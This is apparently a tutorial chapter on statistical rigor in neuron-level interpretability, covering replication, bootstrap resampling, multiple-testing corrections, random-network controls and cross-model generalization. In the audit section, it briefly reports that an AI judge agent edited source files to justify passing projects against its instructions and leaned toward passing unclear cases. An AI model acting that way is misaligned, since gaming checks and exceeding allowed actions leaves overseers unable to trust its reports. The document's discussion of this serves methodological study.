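| Run the same code on the same data | Missing files, unset seeds, effects of software updates | Errors in the code, which recur |
| Write new code from the published description | Bugs in the original code, choices that the description leaves out | Faults in the data and labels |
| Test the claim on new text or another model | Findings that hold only for the original text or model | The cause of a failure, if several things changed at once |

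For example, rerunning Fan and colleagues' Probeless code should reproduce their ranking, but coding their printed formula, with its missing absolute value, would not.

A failed repetition does not always refute the claim. If the code no longer runs, the published numbers lack support, but the claim may still be true. If a finding fails on a second model, it may still hold for the first.

### An audit of 30 projects

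Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code to check 30 interpretability projects by running their code. Ten were repositories from published research by humans. An AI agent wrote the other 20, half on known results and half on open questions. The checking agent compared each report with the code, ran the code, and tried to reproduce the results in a fresh session without seeing the report. It then filled in a pass-or-fail checklist. One item required the new results to be within 5% of the originals.

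Over 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the results. A failure does not necessarily mean that a finding was wrong, because code that crashed or repeated itself could also fail a project, and an item counted as failed if the judge failed it in any of three runs. The results on uncertainty are easier to interpret. All 20 agent-written projects and four of the ten human ones failed the item that asks for error bars, intervals or significance tests.

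In one agent-written project on how a model predicts acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66. The replication got 0.72, which is 9% higher and outside the fixed 5% tolerance. The original code used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, the 95% interval for the original result is about 0.31 to 0.85, so the two results are statistically compatible. The report should have disclosed the subset, but an interval would have been a better test of the replication than a fixed tolerance.

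Bai and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human evaluators on more than 80% of checklist items. Chance accounts for much of this agreement, because the judge passed about three quarters of the items, and two evaluators who each passed three quarters at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

The judge caught 67 of the 87 problems that the humans found and reported 51 others. It is hard to say how many of the 51 are real, because only one person evaluated each project, and all three evaluators were authors of the study who also rated the judge's work. An appendix gives 4.57 problems per project that only the judge found, which would make 137 in total, not 51.

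In early runs, the judge sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this, but the judge still tended to pass unclear cases. It is useful for finding code that does not run, since it took an hour or less for most projects, while humans averaged 2.2 hours. A person should still confirm each failure, and a pass is weak evidence.

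### Resampling the data

A bootstrap resample imitates a new dataset. The researcher draws sentences at random from the original data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the resample is as large as the original. Some sentences occur several times, and about 37% do not occur at all. Ranking the neurons on 100 such resamples shows how often each neuron reaches the top 50. A neuron that reaches the top 50 in 98 resamples is a much more reliable finding than one that does so in 52, even if the two are adjacent in the original ranking.

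The unit of resampling should match the claim. For a claim about past-tense verbs in general, the researcher should resample distinct verbs and keep all the occurrences of each. If the researcher resamples single occurrences instead, a frequent verb such as "said" will be about equally common in every resample, so the results cannot show whether a neuron ranks high mainly because of that one word.

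Yan and colleagues used the bootstrap for the reverse task of describing neurons. For each neuron in an image model, they found the best concept in each of 100 resamples. They then added concepts to a set, most frequent first, until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 results. The set has one concept when the neuron's description is clear and more when it is uncertain.

They also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept, though the procedure is useful without this guarantee. The proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score beats all others by a fixed margin, which is doubtful for neurons that respond to several things. It also treats the 100 resamples as independent trials, although they all come from one dataset and share its peculiarities. The printed formula probably contains an error, because the guaranteed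 probability falls as the set covers more of the results and reaches zero when it covers all 100.

### Comparing a method with itself

Suppose a method's top-50 sets from two resamples share 60% of their neurons, and its top-50 set shares 55% with another method's. Most of the 45% difference between the methods could be noise, because resampling alone changes 40% of the first method's set. The gap between 60% and 55% is two and a half neurons, and the overlap of a single pair of sets can easily vary by more than that.

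Self-overlap also limits how much two methods can agree. Let $a_n$ be the probability that neuron $n$ is in method A's top-k set for a random resample, and $b_n$ the same probability for method B. For sets from different resamples, the expected shared fractions are

$$s_{AA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_n a_n^2 \qquad s_{BB} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_n b_n^2 \qquad s_{AB} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_n a_n b_n \leq \sqrt{s_{AA}\,s_{BB}}$$

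The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing the overlap between the methods by this limit shows how close they come to the maximum agreement their noise allows.

| A with itself | B with itself | A with B | Limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 92% |
| 60% | 95% | 55% | 75% | 73% |
| 95% | 95% | 55% | 95% | 58% |

An overlap of 55% is weak evidence of a real difference between the methods in the first row, but strong evidence in the last row, where both methods nearly always produce the same selections when rerun.

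The calculation requires different resamples for A and B. If both methods rank neurons on the same resample, the same sampling noise affects both rankings, and their overlap can exceed the limit. Twenty resamples give 190 pairs for each self-overlap and 380 for the overlap between methods. The pairs are not independent, so treating them as 380 separate measurements would make the interval too narrow.

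Researchers can use the same comparison for random seeds and settings if they change one thing at a time. For example, they could train a linear probe with 20 seeds on fixed data, then try several regularization penalties that perform about equally well on the development set. Probeless itself has no seed, but the sample of negative examples still varies.

Self-overlap can be low because too little text makes the scores noisy, in which case it rises as the researcher adds more text. It can also be low because several neurons carry the same information, and a method may then keep choosing different ones however much text it gets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this second problem non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits several answers equally well, and recommends reporting the whole group of answers. For neurons 12 and 340, which rise and fall together,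 the researcher would report the pair as the finding.

### Instability in attribution methods

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of variation for circuits. They studied connections between components, not single neurons. However, they used attribution patching and variants of integrated gradients, which also rank neurons. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

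Much of the variation comes from the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection often had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. Two connections whose scores differ by less than that can still easily swap ranks.

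The next table shows how much whole circuits changed. The last column converts the IoU into a shared fraction, assuming circuits of equal size.

| What changed | Mean IoU between circuits | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 72% |
| New dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But a new dataset also contains sampling noise, so it should change the circuits at least as much as a resample of the same size. The new datasets may have been larger. The paraphrasing average also leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the rows do not cover the same tasks.

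Changing the settings had larger effects. For indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit had an IoU of only 0.071 with the most typical of seven circuits. The circuits were tiny, though, and these two shared one of the 14 connections found in either. All seven also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the result is weak evidence about circuits that match the model well.

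The year task gives better evidence that different settings can produce quite different circuits of similar quality. Several circuits for this task disagreed with the model on only 20% of prompts, yet their IoU with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean IoU is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two top-50 sets of neurons reach that value when they share about 44 neurons. A method can miss this threshold and still find a stable core. If it always selects the same 30 neurons and fills the other 20 places from a large group of near-ties, its IoU is only about 0.43. Reporting how often the method selects each neuron would identify those 30.

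Better scoring can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests a new scoring method, CEAP, on GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits CEAP found overlapped across resamples at least as much as those from a common integrated-gradients method, and were about equally faithful. The study also found that different prompt templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. A ranking averaged over templates may therefore not describe any single template's circuit, so neurons are worth ranking separately for each template first.

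### Testing thousands of neurons at once

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, as was common at the time.

The layer outputs of BERT-base contain 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons. If none of them responds to a concept and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is 0.05 × 9,216, or about 461. If 600 neurons pass, more than three quarters of them could be false positives. The actual number of false positives can be far from 461 because neurons are correlated. In the extreme case of 9,216 identical neurons, there would be a 5% chance that all of them pass together and a 95% chance that none do.

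Two corrections are common. Bonferroni's divides 5% by the number of tests, so a neuron needs a p-value below 0.0000054. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position $i$ at which

$$p_{(i)} \leq 0.05 \times \frac{i}{9{,}216}$$

and accepts the neurons up to that position. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the accepted neurons are false positives.

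Shuffling the labels gives p-values without assuming a distribution, but the smallest possible p-value after $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$. Twenty shuffles are enough for a single test at the 5% level, but a Bonferroni correction for 9,216 neurons would require 184,319. An alternative that takes about a thousand shuffles is to record only the highest score among all the neurons in each shuffle. A neuron is significant if its real score exceeds at least 95% of these maxima. This method accounts for correlations between neurons, but it needs a score with a common scale, such as correlation. Otherwise, a few neurons with large activations would set the threshold.

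With plenty of data, even small differences can be statistically significant. For example, with 1,742 past-tense verbs and as many negatives, a neuron can pass the Bonferroni threshold when its means for the two groups differ by only 0.15 standard deviations. The size of the difference therefore matters more than whether it is significant.

Selecting the best neuron also inflates its score. Suppose none of 768 independent neurons carries any information about the class, and a researcher has 100 examples of each class. The neuron that looks best will typically show a difference of almost half a standard deviation between the classes, which disappears on new data. Researchers therefore need separate data to measure how good a selected neuron is.

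Error margins need a similar correction. Yan and colleagues derive worst-case margins for several scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the score on a sample is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true value, where $m$ is the effective number of tokens. For accuracy, every token counts. For IoU, only the tokens that activate the neuron or carry the concept count. For AUROC, $m$ is the number of tokens times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share that carries the concept. Their theorem covers many concepts for one neuron, but the same argument works for many neurons and one concept if $\delta$ is divided by the number of neurons. For 10,000 tokens and a confidence of 95%, the margins are as follows.

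| Score | Effective tokens | Margin for one neuron | Margin for all 9,216 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| IoU, 500 tokens in the union | 500 | 0.061 | 0.113 |
| AUROC, concept on 1% of tokens | 99 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

With these margins, a neuron with an IoU of 0.60 does not reliably rank above one with 0.45. Real errors are usually smaller than a worst-case margin, but the theorem assumes independent samples, and words from the same text are not independent.

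### Random networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment with an untrained BERT model whose weights are random. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, some directions in its activations correlated "significantly" with the reviews' sentiment. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

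A correction should remove the correlations, but the probe's success probably has a different cause. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so its activations reflect which words a sentence contains, and words like "terrible" predict a bad review. The activations do encode the information, but the probe's success doesn't show that training put it there or that the network computes sentiment.

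The problem extends to sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores for the autoencoders' features do not always separate trained networks from random ones. This may be because a random network preserves structure already present in the text.

Each control answers a different question, so one is not enough.

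| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the score arise by chance? |
| Network with random weights | Did training contribute to the result? |
| Trained network with one block reset to random weights | Did training of this block contribute? |
| Random rotation of a layer's output | Are single neurons special, or would any directions do? |

The last control, rotation, is especially useful for neuron rankings. It replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. This loses no information, so an unpenalised linear probe on the whole layer does equally well before and after. If the top ten mixtures predict tense as well as the top ten neurons, the layer encodes tense, but not in particular neurons.

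Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level if the trained network scores higher than all of them, since the p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. Rotations and shuffled labels need less compute because they reuse saved activations.

### New text and new models

Resampling cannot show how a neuron behaves on other kinds of text, because every resample comes from the same source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The sentences that activated it most strongly suggested a different simple concept in each of three datasets, including a collection of books. The study recommends distinguishing concepts that hold within one dataset from concepts that hold globally. A ranking made on newspaper text therefore needs testing on text such as fiction or conversation before anyone calls its top neurons "the past-tense neurons".

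A claim about a second model must first say what should recur. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so if neuron 249 responds to gerunds in one model, there is no reason to expect this of neuron 249 in a model trained from another random seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a finding can carry over:

- **Functional:** some component in each model does the same job.
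- **Developmental:** it appears at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** it is at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relational:** it works with similar other components.
- **Configurational:** its weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all sizes, but the layer they appeared in varied, even between seeds of the same size. He identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to predictions. He also studied attention heads rather than neurons, so whether neurons behave the same way is an open question.

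Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measure whether two models solve a task in the same way. They create variants of each model by changing parts that do not matter for the task, then check whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score ranges from 0, when this comparison always distinguishes the two models, to 1, when it cannot.

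On indirect object identification, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. A claim about GPT-2 small is therefore more likely to hold for GPT-2 medium than for a Pythia model, at least on this task. Sun and Toneva relied on earlier circuit analyses of these models to know which parts did not matter, so the method does not yet replace those analyses.

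### A study plan and what to report

The following plan is for a comparison of several methods on one concept.

1. **Write down the claim and its test first.** For example: "On held-out news text, a linear classifier recognises past tense at least five points more accurately from Probeless's top 20 neurons in layer 7 of BERT-base than from the average random 20." A dated public file prevents later changes to the layer, the number of neurons or the threshold. Exploratory work does not need this, but its results should be labelled as exploratory.
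2. **Separate the data.** One part is for ranking neurons, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. A further set of texts should come from a different source.
3. **Measure self-overlap.** Run every method on at least 20 resamples, or 100 if the cost allows, and repeat any method that involves chance with several seeds.
4. **Add baselines.** These include random neurons, a ranking by variance, shuffled labels, and random networks or rotations.
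5. **Test use separately from encoding.** If the claim is that the model uses the neurons, add an intervention test with at least two kinds of replacement.
6. **Run the final test once.** Then test the same claim on the new texts and on a second model.

The published results should include:

- the original claim and test, with any later changes and the reasons for them
- every concept, layer, method and setting tried, including those that showed nothing (20 concepts, 12 layers and 6 methods give 1,440 results, and the best of these will look impressive by chance)
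- intervals for accuracies, overlaps and intervention effects, with a statement of whether they cover variation in the data, the seeds or both
- the labelled words, the data splits and the rule for choosing negative examples
- the exact model revision, library versions, code commit and seeds
- the signed score of every neuron in every resample, and not only the top-k sets

A score file for BERT-base's 9,216 neurons and 100 resamples takes about 3.7 MB per method and concept. Other researchers can use it to choose a different $k$, check which neurons were nearly tied, or compare a new method with the old ones without running the model again.
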